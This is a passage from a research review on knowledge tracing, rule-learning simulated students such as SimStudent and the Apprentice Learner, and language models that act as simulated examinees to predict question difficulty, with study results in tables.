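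Adding a neural network to the reference model raised accuracy in the uncertain band by 8.9 percentage points in the first set and 2.8 in the second, compared with 0.3 points or less in the most certain band. The uncertain answers are therefore not pure noise, as they would be if these benchmarks were exhausted. However, part of the gain reflects weaknesses of the reference model, and the method does not measure how far today's best models are from the limit. A second reference model, built from question difficulty and student ability, gave a similar pattern.

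### General language models and small specialized ones

Most tracing models represent a question only by a number, but a language model can read its text. In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. Their dataset, FoundationalASSIST, contains 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students to 3,395 mathematics problems, with the full text of each problem and what the student wrote. They gave a student's history to four language models that had not been trained on the task and asked them to predict whether the next answer would be correct.

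The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly predicted whether a student would answer a problem correctly 56.2 percent of the time, with an AUC of 0.559. Always predicting "correct" would have scored 51.3 percent. Histories of 400 answers helped no more than histories of 50. The models also overpredicted success. Llama-3.3-70B was right in 85.4 percent of the cases where the student succeeded and in 12.6 percent of those where the student failed. The models were better at judging problems than at tracking a student. When Worden and colleagues asked which of two problems was harder, the models chose correctly up to 68.6 percent of the time.

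The researchers' choice of test questions made the task unusually hard. From each run of ten answers, they took the first correct one and the first wrong one, where both existed. This gave strong and weak students nearly equal success rates in the sample, so knowing that a student was strong helped little. The researchers compared the four models with a constant guess, not with a specialized tracing model, which would probably also score lower on such a sample. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

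*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on 64,000 answers from an online learning platform. The costs are for 40 predictions for each of 100,000 students.

| Model | Accuracy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own small tracing model | 72.8% | under $2 |
| SAKT | 72.7% | under $2 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% | under $2 |
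| Llama-1B, trained on the task | 71.0% | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | $1,230 |
| Baseline that ignores the student | 66.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | $24,741 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | $2,322 |

The specialized models have fewer than a million parameters and took under a quarter of a second per student, while the language models took between 3 seconds and 55 minutes. The longest times come from running open models one prediction at a time on a machine without a graphics processor, so they exaggerate the difference. Most of the researchers work for Eedi, an education company, and they chose small, cheap language models. Three of those models failed to beat a baseline that uses no information about the student, which the choice of hardware does not explain.

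In *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) wrote out each student's history as text and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to output "Correct" or "Incorrect" for the next question. Its AUC was 0.903, against 0.732 for deep knowledge tracing. The AUC fell to 0.771 when question numbers replaced the question text, so most of the advantage came from the wording. The model did equally well on ten questions left out of its training, but the conventional models were less accurate on them.

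The size of this advantage is doubtful. Deep knowledge tracing was right 63.2 percent of the time in this experiment. Since 62.3 percent of the answers in the data were correct, always predicting a correct answer would have done almost as well, which suggests a poorly tuned competitor. Jiang and colleagues obtained 0.800 for AKT, compared with Norris and colleagues' 0.724, though on a different selection of data from the same 2020 competition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' trained Llama model did slightly worse than the specialized models, and Hooshyar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with the same result. Language models clearly improve with training on student records, but tests on more datasets are needed to show whether they then overtake good tracing models.

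### Accurate predictions with no learning in them

A model can achieve any of these scores without capturing learning. In a class where nobody learns anything, half the students might always have a 90 percent chance of answering correctly, and the other half a 30 percent chance. A model that only identified which half each student belonged to would have an AUC of 0.81, as high as good tracing models achieve on real data. Adding the difficulty of each question would raise it further.

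Psychologists have long modeled test answers in this way. In the simplest version, the chance of success depends only on the difference between a student's ability and a question's difficulty, just as the expected score in chess depends on the difference between two players' Elo ratings. Such a model can predict answers well even though it implies that lessons never improve a student's chance of success. A high AUC is therefore not a reason to trust a tracing model's forecast of improvement.

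Kostanian and Beklaryan show how a parameter can mislead even in a model that includes change over time. They fitted a model to the records of 25,000 learners, with a separate forgetting rate for each topic. The rates had a correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty. This is not evidence that people forget hard topics faster, because the correlation was still 0.83 after they shuffled the order of each learner's answers, which removes any trace of forgetting. A model with one forgetting rate for all topics predicted the answers just as accurately.

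The researchers then kept the real practice schedule and simulated answers with the same true forgetting rate for every topic. The fitted rates still correlated with difficulty at 0.72. In the real records, 97 percent of the gaps between answers were shorter than an hour, so the data contained little information about forgetting, and the fitted rates reflected difficulty instead. In simulations with planned blocks of practice and longer rests, the fitted rates partly reflected the true ones, and shuffling removed this relationship. The relationship appeared only when the researchers chose settings in which forgetting visibly affected the answers.

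The same check suits T. If a lesson's learning probability hardly changes after someone shuffles the answers, it does not measure learning.

### When different parameters fit the same answers

Researchers often summarize practice with a learning curve, the error rate plotted against the number of practice opportunities. In the Bayesian model, the average error rate on exercise n is

s + (1 − s − g)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹.

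*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* points out that this curve is an exponential with three free numbers, while the model has four parameters, so different parameter values can give the same curve. The example values, in which 30 percent of learners start with the skill, give 0.10 + 0.49 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹. An initial mastery of zero with a guess probability of 0.41 gives exactly the same curve. After ten exercises, the two sets of values imply mastery of 0.86 and 0.80 but the same expected score of 0.80. Comparing predicted scores is therefore safer than comparing predicted mastery.

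The learning probability, T, is the same in both descriptions, so it can be used to rank lessons. If the model includes forgetting, however, the steepness of the curve depends on the sum of the learning and forgetting probabilities, so the curve alone no longer determines T.

Individual answers contain more information than the average curve. After one correct answer, the first description gives a 70 percent chance of another and the second gives 48 percent, so they can be distinguished with enough records. Kostanian and Beklaryan credit Doroudi and Brunskill with proving that, under mild conditions, the full records determine all the parameters of the Bayesian model. In practice, the best-fitting values may contradict the parameters' names. For example, the "slip" probability may be so high that people who have mastered a skill usually fail. Pradhan and colleagues prevent this by capping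 guess and slip at 0.5, although the cap cannot make up for information missing from the answers.

### A new strategy has no learning probability

Before a skill can be traced, someone must decide which exercises require it. For *ConceptKT*, Kang, Tang and Yen (2026) had three experts in mathematics education label problems using 55 concepts. The experts' agreement was 0.68 on the concepts a problem requires and 0.63 on the concepts a student's mistake shows to be missing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A strategy that a chess engine has just discovered lacks the settled curriculum and established names that school mathematics has, and experts may disagree about which positions call for it.

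Even with perfect labels, T can't be estimated, because nobody has practiced the strategy and there are no answers to estimate it from. Borrowing a value from a similar skill helps little. In Corbett and Anderson's programming course, estimates of T for different groups of rules ranged from 0 to 1. If initial mastery is 0.30, three exercises would leave it at 0.30 with the lowest value and raise it to 1 with the highest.

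Estimating T from a pilot study takes many people. Pradhan and colleagues simulated 100 learners working on 30 problems and kept 80 percent of the answers. The fitted learning probability was 0.047, with a standard deviation of 0.007, against a true value of 0.04. That is a good estimate, but the simulated learners followed the model exactly, which real people do not. At 100 people per strategy, a thousand strategies would need 100,000 people.

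A language model trained on student records avoids part of this problem because it can process the text of a question that nobody has answered. However, the ten new questions in Norris and colleagues' test came from the same school subject as the training questions, and the model predicted whether students would answer them correctly, not what they would learn from them. In the Bayesian model, T does not change if someone rewrites the lesson to explain the strategy better. To forecast learning from a strategy with no records, a model must derive the rate of learning from the material itself, for instance by being a program that learns the skill.

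## Simulated students that learn rules from examples

A simulated student, in the stronger sense, is a program that takes a lesson and gets better at the task. It starts with a few general abilities, such as multiplying two numbers, then solves the exercises and receives the same corrections a person would. Researchers compare it with people only afterward, so, unlike knowledge tracing, it can make predictions about a lesson nobody has taken.

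### Facts that fade and rules that earn rewards

These programs borrow from ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's theory of human thinking, which researchers also run as software. Anderson (1996) held that the power of human thought depends on how much knowledge a person has encoded and how effectively they use it. ACT-R divides that knowledge into facts and condition-action rules.

A fact, such as 7 × 8 = 56, has an activation, which determines how quickly and reliably the model recalls it. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the basic formula:

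B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the time since one use of the fact, and the decay rate d is usually 0.5. If someone used the fact 1, 4 and 16 minutes ago, its activation is ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.56. An hour later it has fallen to −1.00. If the person then uses the fact again, its activation a minute later is 0.31.

A rule might be "if the denominators are equal, then add the numerators". Each rule has a utility that reflects the rewards it has earned. When several rules apply, the model usually picks the one with the highest utility, but random noise sometimes lets another win. After a reward R, the utility U moves part of the way toward it, in an update that *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) likens to reinforcement learning:

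U_new = U + α(R − U)

With a learning rate α of 0.2 and a reward of 1 each time, a new rule's utility rises from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.36. Practice therefore speeds up recall and makes the model more likely to choose successful rules.

Forgetting has been harder to model. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter built an ACT-R model of people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 subtasks. The model fit the first four trials well, but they had to change the retention equation before its forgetting matched the data.

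*Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues, 2025) raises the larger objection that many such models start with hand-coded knowledge suited to the task and only get faster at it. A student who could solve every problem before the lesson wouldn't count as having learned anything. SimStudent and the later Apprentice Learner instead have to work out the rules themselves.

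### How SimStudent learns to divide both sides

Both programs practice in tutoring software, which marks each step right or wrong and demonstrates the next step on request. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) describes SimStudent working on the equation 2x = 8. At first SimStudent has no rule that applies, so it requests a demonstration, and the software demonstrates "divide 2".

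SimStudent now has to learn how to produce that step, where to find the numbers for it and when to take it. To learn how, it searches its stock of simple functions for a combination that reproduces the demonstration. It finds one that takes the first whole number on the left side and writes it after "divide". To learn where, it records which worksheet cells the step used, and after a demonstration on another line it generalizes the location to any line. To learn when, it compares situations where the step was right with those where it was wrong.

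The first rule is often too broad. In one run described by Matsuda, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Model of How Learner Errors Arise from Weak Prior Knowledge*, SimStudent had learned this rule:

IF the left side has a coefficient and the right side is a number, THEN divide both sides by the first number on the left.

On an equation such as x/3 = 5, the rule divides by 3, when the correct step is to multiply by 3. The tutor marked this kind of step wrong, and SimStudent revised the rule. SimStudent had no function for extracting a coefficient, but the new rule finds it by dividing the left side by the first letter on that side. It then divides both sides of the equation by the coefficient. For 2x, the coefficient is 2x/x, or 2. For x/3 it would be 1/3, and dividing by 1/3 is the same as multiplying by 3.

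Matsuda and colleagues tested whether shallow prior knowledge explains students' mistakes. They gave one version of SimStudent functions specific to algebra, such as "get the denominator", and gave another version superficial functions, such as "get the first number". After 20 training problems, the first version scored 82 percent and the second 66 percent. The second version made as many as 22 of the errors that real students had made on the test equations, while the first made hardly any. This match is less impressive than a blind prediction would be, because the researchers chose the superficial functions after studying students' errors.

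The rules can also supply the list of skills that knowledge tracing needs. SimStudent learned one rule for 3x = 12 and another for −x = 12, where the coefficient isn't written out. The experts' list treated these as a single skill, but real students fail much more often on the second kind. Koedinger and colleagues found that SimStudent's skill lists predicted students' answers better than hand-made lists in three of four subjects, but the improvements were tiny. In algebra, the typical error fell from 0.4024 to 0.3999.

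### Predicting two experiments with people

In *Model Human Learners*, MacLellan (2025) tested whether the Apprentice Learner could predict which of two lessons people learn more from. He used two experiments that other researchers had run, one on the order of problems and one on their design. For each participant, he created a simulated student and had it practice in the same condition.

In the first experiment, by Patel, Liu and Koedinger (2016), 79 students solved 24 fraction additions and 24 fraction multiplications. One group solved the problems in blocks by type, and the other solved them in random order. Everyone then took an eight-problem test without hints or feedback. The random-order group made more errors during practice but did better on the test. The simulated students showed the same pattern.

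The second experiment, by Lee, Betts and Anderson (2015), used number puzzles made of boxes and arrows. The 202 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, had to discover the rule from feedback alone. Only the correct procedure gave a whole number in the constrained version, while wrong procedures could also give one in the unconstrained version. MacLellan compared the participants with the program only on the 16 hard puzzles, where prior knowledge is of little use.

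| | People | Simulated students |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions: odds of success in practice, mixed relative to blocked | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fractions: odds of success on the test, mixed relative to blocked | 2.35 | 7.75 |
| Puzzles: accuracy, constrained | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Puzzles: accuracy, unconstrained | 8.8% | 10.0% |

The program correctly predicted the direction of every effect but greatly overestimated the benefit of mixing on the fractions test. For a student with a 50 percent chance of solving a problem after blocked practice, the human odds ratio of 2.35 means a 70 percent chance after mixed practice, while the program's 7.75 means 89 percent. The human effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 (no effect) to 5.52. The program also failed every first problem, whereas people, who already knew some fractions, failed 53.8 percent.

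Koedinger and colleagues explain an earlier SimStudent result by the greater number of chances that mixed practice gives a learner to correct rules that are too broad. In a block of additions with equal denominators, "keep the denominator" is always right. In a mixed sequence, a student soon tries it on a multiplication and gets corrected. Choosing between the two lessons by errors during practice would have favored the blocked one, even though it was the worse lesson.

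The puzzles let MacLellan test Lee, Betts and Anderson's explanation that constrained puzzles helped because whole numbers are easier to calculate with. The program also benefited from constrained puzzles, even though it handles fractions and whole numbers equally well. MacLellan suggests that constrained puzzles leave less room for misinterpretation. The answer to one unconstrained puzzle is 4, which a learner can get from 7 − 3 (the correct procedure), 2 + 2 or 2 × 2. The answer to the matching constrained puzzle can be explained in only one way. Easier arithmetic may still help people, but the program's results show that a learner can benefit from constrained puzzles without it.

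Guessing would get all three directions right one time in eight. MacLellan and others had already used the Apprentice Learner on the fractions experiment, so that result isn't new evidence. Koedinger and colleagues say the most reliable test is to use the program to choose between lessons before running the experiment on people.

### How many explanations an example allows

If MacLellan is right about ambiguity, a researcher could estimate how teachable an example is by counting the wrong explanations that also fit it. The count can be very large. Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp (2026), in *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures*, point out that a learner who sees 5² turn into 25 could explain it as 5², as 5 × 5 or even as (−5)². People presumably don't consider them all, so the count should give more weight to the explanations they would try first.

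The program matches the parts of an expression before and after a step, then searches near each matching part for an explanation of the changed number. It was not given the rule for derivatives, but when given 4x⁶ and its derivative, 24x⁵, it matches 4 with 24 and 6 with 5. It explains 24 as 4 × 6, using the 6 visible in the expression, and 5 as 6 − 1, using a 1 and a subtraction that are not visible.

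The first explanation that worked was the intended one for 104 of the 120 changed numbers in 70 worked steps, compared with 32 when the program searched in random order. The ordered search needed 2,442 trial calculations instead of about 39,000. It is efficient, but Lee and colleagues have not tested whether people search in the same order. They propose an experiment that moves the relevant numbers nearer or farther away and measures people's explanations, errors and response times.

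### What the student already knows

The simulated students in the fractions experiment were all beginners, but in *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning*, MacLellan, Stowers and Brady (2024) gave each simulated student the starting knowledge of a particular person. An optimizer tried different combinations of fraction skills and settings, such as how often to guess, and kept the one that best reproduced the person's early answers. For 15 students, models tuned to each student's first five problems predicted answers to the next 15 better than a generic beginner did. This tuning uses human data, as knowledge tracing does, but the program still has to learn the missing skills by itself.

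The researchers then simulated lessons that two of the students had never received, including one that began in blocks and gradually became mixed. For the weaker student, the error rate fell to about 20 percent by the third practice opportunity in this new lesson, by the fifth in the blocked lesson and by the fifteenth in the mixed one. There are no human data to check this forecast against. MacLellan and colleagues also didn't give their simulated students a final test, so the forecast covers only errors during practice. In the original experiment, judging the lessons by those errors would have favored the wrong one.

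Learning speed also matters because a program that needs thousands of examples can't show what a person would learn from ten. In *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, Weitekamp and colleagues counted the problems each program needed before its average error fell below 10 percent.

| Learner | Fractions | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with demonstrations | 11,315 | 9,496 |
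| Decision tree, with demonstrations | 1,944 | 7,816 |
| Separate learning of how; where and when combined | 17 | 270 |
| Separate learning of how, where and when | 20 | 19 |
| People | about 9–14 | – |

Splitting the task into how, where and when makes it easier to tell what went wrong. After an error, the program can keep a correct calculation and change only the condition for using it. However, the comparison favors the rule learners, because they could already add and multiply, while the neural network had to choose from 2,702 possible entries without calculating. Earlier networks with more suitable actions still needed thousands of attempts. The human figure is also approximate, because the researchers shifted people's data by six problems to match the starting error rates.

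### Language models in the same tutoring software

*TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) connects AI agents to existing tutoring software covering 223 domains. The researchers had records from 192 people in 30 of those domains, so they ran two language models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o, through the same kinds of problems. After each attempt, the software added the problem state, the model's answer and the correction to the model's next prompt. The models' weights did not change. Averaged over the 30 domains, the two models' learning curves looked much like the human one.

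The researchers warn against taking this as evidence that the models learned mathematics. Both had already trained on more mathematics problems than a person meets in a lifetime. The researchers suspect that the accumulated examples mainly showed the models where to enter answers and in what order. In the same study, GPT-4o produced a correct next step in these domains 71 percent of the time without any earlier attempts to draw on, and Haiku 50 percent, which fits this suspicion.

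One check would be to keep the layout of the answer boxes but change the mathematics between the examples and the test. If the examples still reduced errors as quickly, the models would have been learning the interface. An average over 30 domains can also hide large differences within them.

### Similar error rates with different errors

Even a program that starts without the skill can match people's error rates for the wrong reasons. In *Investigating Differential Error Types between Human and Simulated Learners*, Weitekamp, Ye and colleagues compared the Apprentice Learner with 117 students learning fractions. They gave one version enough practice beforehand to match the students' initial error rate to within 0.1 percentage points. It then improved about 2.1 times as fast as the students.

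The researchers also separated the errors into wrong values, work on the wrong step and requests for help. People entered wrong values 1.7 times as often as they worked on the wrong step, compared with 1.1 times for the program. During the first five practice opportunities, requests for help made up 5 percent of people's errors and 26 percent of the program's. The program never makes arithmetic slips, which probably partly explains its lower share of wrong values, and it requests a demonstration where a person might guess. A lesson designer who relied on it would focus too much on the order of steps and too little on arithmetic.

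Because researchers can inspect the rules, they can trace such differences to a missing ability and add it. In *Content Matters*, Rachatasumrit, Carvalho and colleagues added forgetting, using a version of ACT-R's activation formula. They simulated an experiment in which 95 people learned about the areas of shapes. Some participants learned the formulas as facts, and others learned to apply them. After one worked example, half of the lessons had only practice questions, while the others alternated between examples and questions. The table shows the simulated students' gains in percentage points.

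| | Facts: mostly practice | Facts: examples and practice | Skills: mostly practice | Skills: examples and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without forgetting | 20.0 | 21.6 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| With forgetting | 15.6 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 19.9 |

People learned facts better from practice and skills better from examples. The program reproduced this only when it included forgetting. Without forgetting, it recommended the wrong lesson for facts. The researchers set the memory parameters by hand, so the result needs checking on another task.

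Simulated students can also make mistakes that no person would make. In *Toward a Reflective SimStudent*, MacLellan, Matsuda and Koedinger (2013) reduced the number of such mistakes by letting the program use background knowledge to reject implausible steps before trying them.

### What a game strategy or a proof would require

These simulated students work because researchers carefully prepare each subject for them. For three-digit addition, Weitekamp and colleagues supplied functions that return the ones digit, the tens digit and the sum of two or three numbers, and marked which numbers each demonstration had used. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that rule-based students need so much hand-built structure that they scale poorly to open-ended subjects.

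For a chess strategy, someone would first have to list the features of a position that a player might notice, such as open files, weak pawns and exposed kings. This list largely determines the result. The program can't learn a strategy that depends on a missing feature, however easy it is for people, but it may learn one from a single example if the list contains exactly the right feature. Researchers may not know which features matter for a newly discovered strategy.

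The program would also need feedback on individual moves, because the result of a game comes too late to show which rule was wrong. A chess engine could mark each move as good or bad, but it would also reward a good move chosen for a bad reason. Varied positions would help, as mixed practice did with fractions, because a wrong rule is unlikely to give the right move in all of them.

A formal proof is easier to represent, since each step turns one symbolic expression into another, and a proof checker can immediately confirm that a step is valid. But a valid step may not help complete the proof, so the program would also need a signal that the step is useful. The search also grows quickly with each added step. With five operations and ten numbers, there are 5 × 10 × 10, or 500, one-step calculations, and combining each result with another number gives about 25,000. Earlier programs therefore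 usually stop at chains of one to three operations, whereas a mathematician can choose among thousands of known theorems at each step. Long proofs also require intermediate goals. Two related programs, Sierra and AI2T, have a fourth learning mechanism that arranges rules into tasks and subtasks, but researchers have applied it only in limited domains.

The network task of Brinkmann and colleagues would be an easier first trial because it has few features, mainly the points on each link and the region each link leads to. After a demonstration, a simulated student would have to choose between explanations such as "take the losing link" and "accept early losses to reach the best region". Researchers could then test it on new networks to see which rule it had learned, and compare its scores with those of the people who watched the same demonstrations.

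## Language models as simulated students for predicting difficulty

Someone has to prepare a subject by hand before SimStudent or the Apprentice Learner can study it. But a language model can attempt almost any question that fits in a prompt, so it could replace the people who try out new questions for test publishers. Those trials often take hundreds of people per question and risk leaking the question before the real test. Publishers mainly want to know how hard a question is, so most of this research concerns difficulty rather than learning.

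### One scale for students and questions

Publishers usually measure difficulty with item response theory, which places students and questions on the same scale. In its simplest version, which came up under knowledge tracing as a model without learning, each student has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A student with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50 percent chance at difficulty 1 and a 27 percent chance at difficulty 2. One unit on this scale equals about 174 Elo points.

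A program estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together by searching for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. If every student answers every question, the estimated difficulties rank the questions in the same order as the raw pass rates. The theory is more useful when different students answer different questions, because it can then distinguish a hard question from one that was given to weaker students. The same program works on answers from simulated students.

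### Asking a model how hard a question is

The simplest method skips the simulated students and asks a model to rate a question's difficulty. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on about 4,200 questions from a medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and two parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. Each model received each question with its correct answer and estimated the difficulty. The rank correlation with the real difficulties averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. Most ratings were too low and too close together, and the models' ratings were more similar to each other than to the human data.

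In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models what percentage of American students in a given grade would solve a mathematics question. The correlations between the models' estimates and the true percentages were between −0.14 and 0.14. One of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, had reached 0.56 on SAT mathematics in the study by Li and colleagues, so results from one set of questions and one prompt are weak evidence about results from another.

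Comparing questions in pairs works somewhat better. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six open-weight models which of two medical questions was harder. They paired each question with about 40 others and presented every pair in both orders, giving each question half a win if the two verdicts disagreed. They then turned the wins into difficulty scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as item response theory, with the difference between two questions' scores in place of θ − b.

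Gemma 4 31B, the best of the six models, had a correlation of 0.42 on the medical licensing exam when it compared questions in pairs and 0.35 when it rated them from 0 to 100. On an exam for physician assistants, its correlation was 0.44 with pairs and 0.41 with ratings. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave most models about 95 percent of the benefit of 40. More comparisons did not make up for a model's poor judgment, though. Gemma 3 27B's correlation stayed near 0.06 on the physician assistants' exam regardless of how many comparisons it made.

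Direct rating has also improved with newer models. Claude Opus 5 rated each question once, and its ratings had correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with difficulty on two held-out test sets, about as good as the best combination of signals from the open models. GPT-5 had reached 0.36 on the larger set of licensing questions that one of these test sets comes from. These correlations are still modest. Gemma 4, with a correlation of 0.42, picked the harder of two licensing questions 64 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent.

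### A classroom of simulated students

Acquaye and colleagues got much better results when the models answered the questions in the role of students. Their 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government test with published figures for the share of a nationally representative sample who answered each question correctly.

The prompt tells the model to be a student in grade 4, 8 or 12 at one of the test's four official levels, and describes what students at that level can do. For each question, the researchers collected answers from a simulated class of 300, with 75 students at the lowest level ("below basic"), 105 at "basic", 75 at "proficient" and 45 at "advanced". They compared the share of correct answers with the national figure. They also fitted an item response theory model to the answers, with one ability value per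 level. For the Gemma models, the resulting difficulty estimates separated easy from hard questions with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.90.

The study's best-known figures are correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82, for the three grades, between the simulated and real shares of correct answers. They come from averaging the three Gemma models that did best on these same questions, which inflates them slightly. Averaging all ten models gave 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74.

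The researchers also varied how the prompt identified each student, using one small model, Gemma 2 9B:

| Simulated class | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students without names | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 50 students with ID numbers | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 50 students who share one name | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 50 students with varied names | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 300 students without names | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

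Fifty simulated students with varied names predicted difficulty at least as well as 300 without names. The names came from lists associated with four racial or ethnic groups and both genders. Acquaye and colleagues could not tell whether the names helped by making the prompts more specific or by triggering stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. A simpler possibility is that any variation in the prompt makes the answers less alike, so their average is more informative. The ID numbers, which carry no information about a student, also helped, though less than names did.

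Models that were worse at mathematics often predicted difficulty better. Gemma 2 9B solved 72 percent of the questions when it answered as itself, and its correlations were 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93 percent, and its correlations were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.51. Weaker models may make mistakes on the same questions as students, whereas models that can solve almost all of them have to simulate those mistakes. But mathematical ability does not fully explain the differences. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B solved similar shares of the questions, 81 and 83 percent, but Llama's correlations never exceeded 0.44, while Gemma's stayed above 0.70 in every grade. Gemma models may be better at this kind of role-play.

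The method also did much worse on 150 mathematics questions from Eedi for British middle-school students, where Gemma 2 9B reached a correlation of only 0.31. The national test's questions are public, so the models may have trained on them. Acquaye and colleagues doubt that the models had memorized the pass rates, because asking the models for these rates directly produced correlations near zero.

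### Why the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues concluded that models struggle to simulate students, in a paper that appeared only a month before the classroom study. The two findings conflict partly because the figures being compared measure different things. Li and colleagues' average of 0.28 is for direct ratings, which Acquaye and colleagues also found to be poor.

Li and colleagues also tested role-play by telling the models to solve the questions as a weak, average or strong student. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-4o solved 95.2 percent of the medical questions normally and 96.0 percent as a weak student. When each model rated difficulty from several students' points of view, averaging its ratings raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors canceling out, since no single role helped reliably.

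They also treated the 21 models as a class of 21 students and fitted item response theory to their answers. The resulting difficulties correlated with the human ones at between 0.13 and 0.39. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70 percent were solved by over nine in ten models. Counting failures can't rank questions that nearly every simulated student solves. Acquaye and colleagues, by contrast, had 300 answers per question, many from models that made plenty of mistakes.

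The studies also described the students differently. Li and colleagues told the models little beyond "low proficiency" to see how the models would interpret it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, show how much a precise description can matter. They used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had solved, and divided the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number. Each simulated student's prompt listed which of these skills the student had and which the student lacked.

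Without these profiles, Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode solved almost every problem, and its difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real difficulties. The correlation rose to 0.86 when skills were assigned at random, and to 0.90 when combinations of skills matched their frequencies among the real students. The test favors the method because experts chose the five skills to explain these specific problems, so a list of missing skills nearly determines which problems a student will fail. The profiles did not help Qwen 3.5 122B, whose correlation was about 0.5 with or without them.

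The strong reasoning models did best in this experiment, the reverse of the pattern in the classroom study. When the prompt is vague, the simulated student's mistakes may have to come from the model's own weaknesses. When the prompt names the missing skill, a strong model can work out which step the student would get wrong. This difference would explain the conflicting results, but none of these studies tested the same models on the same questions with both kinds of prompt.

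### Training a model to answer at a stated ability

Researchers can train a model on real students' answers instead of describing a student in words. *SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) did this for questions that students answer in their own words or in code. It first fitted an item response theory model to the real scores to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. It then trained a small language model to reproduce each student's answer from the question and the student's ability, written as a number.

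This training rewards the right wording without giving ability any special weight, so the researchers added another stage. Suppose a student with an ability of −1 got a question of difficulty 0 wrong. The formula gives such a student a 0.73 probability of answering wrong and a 0.27 probability of answering right. The program pairs the student's wrong answer with someone else's right answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the wrong one when the prompt states an ability of −1. The actual system uses versions of the formula that allow partial credit.

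To predict the difficulty of a new question, the model answers it as thousands of simulated students whose abilities are distributed like those of real students. A second trained model marks the answers, and fitting an item response theory model to the marks gives the difficulty. The table shows correlations for models with 3 billion parameters on 49 reading questions for grade 6 and 50 Java programming problems.

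| Method | Scores follow stated ability: reading | Scores follow stated ability: Java | Predicted difficulty: reading | Predicted difficulty: Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Training on real answers | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| SMART | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Training on pairs made the simulated students follow their stated ability far more closely, but it hardly changed the difficulty predictions. On the reading questions, copying the difficulty of the most similar known question reached 0.60. With about ten test questions in each round, the smaller differences could be chance. The simulated students also weren't good enough, which is seldom a problem with larger models. When a question asked for a summary of a passage, even students with a high stated ability only listed facts, so the system overestimated how hard these questions were.

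*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026) estimates item characteristic curves, which plot the chance of a correct answer against ability, without generating thousands of answers. Ormerod divided students into 20 ability bands, labeled from "Critical" to "Exemplary", and trained models on 754,000 answers to 275 multiple-choice reading questions. The models first learned to pick an option as a student in a given band might. Further training then adjusted the probabilities they gave to the four options to match the share of students in that band who chose each one.

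For a new question, the model's probability for the correct option in each of the 20 bands gives 20 points on the curve. Ormerod then fitted a formula with a second parameter to these points:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.50 with real difficulty and 0.45 with real discrimination. A conventional text model trained to predict both values directly reached correlations of 0.24 and 0.06.

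On the medical licensing questions, where students' individual answers weren't available for training, the best correlation was 0.38. Claude Opus 5 later reached 0.40 on the same test questions by rating each one once, without training on them. Ormerod considers the method useful for low-stakes screening but not yet reliable enough for important exams. The formula implies that very weak students almost never answer correctly, although guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) extends the approach to curves that allow for guessing and to questions with images.

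### Which questions separate strong students from weak ones

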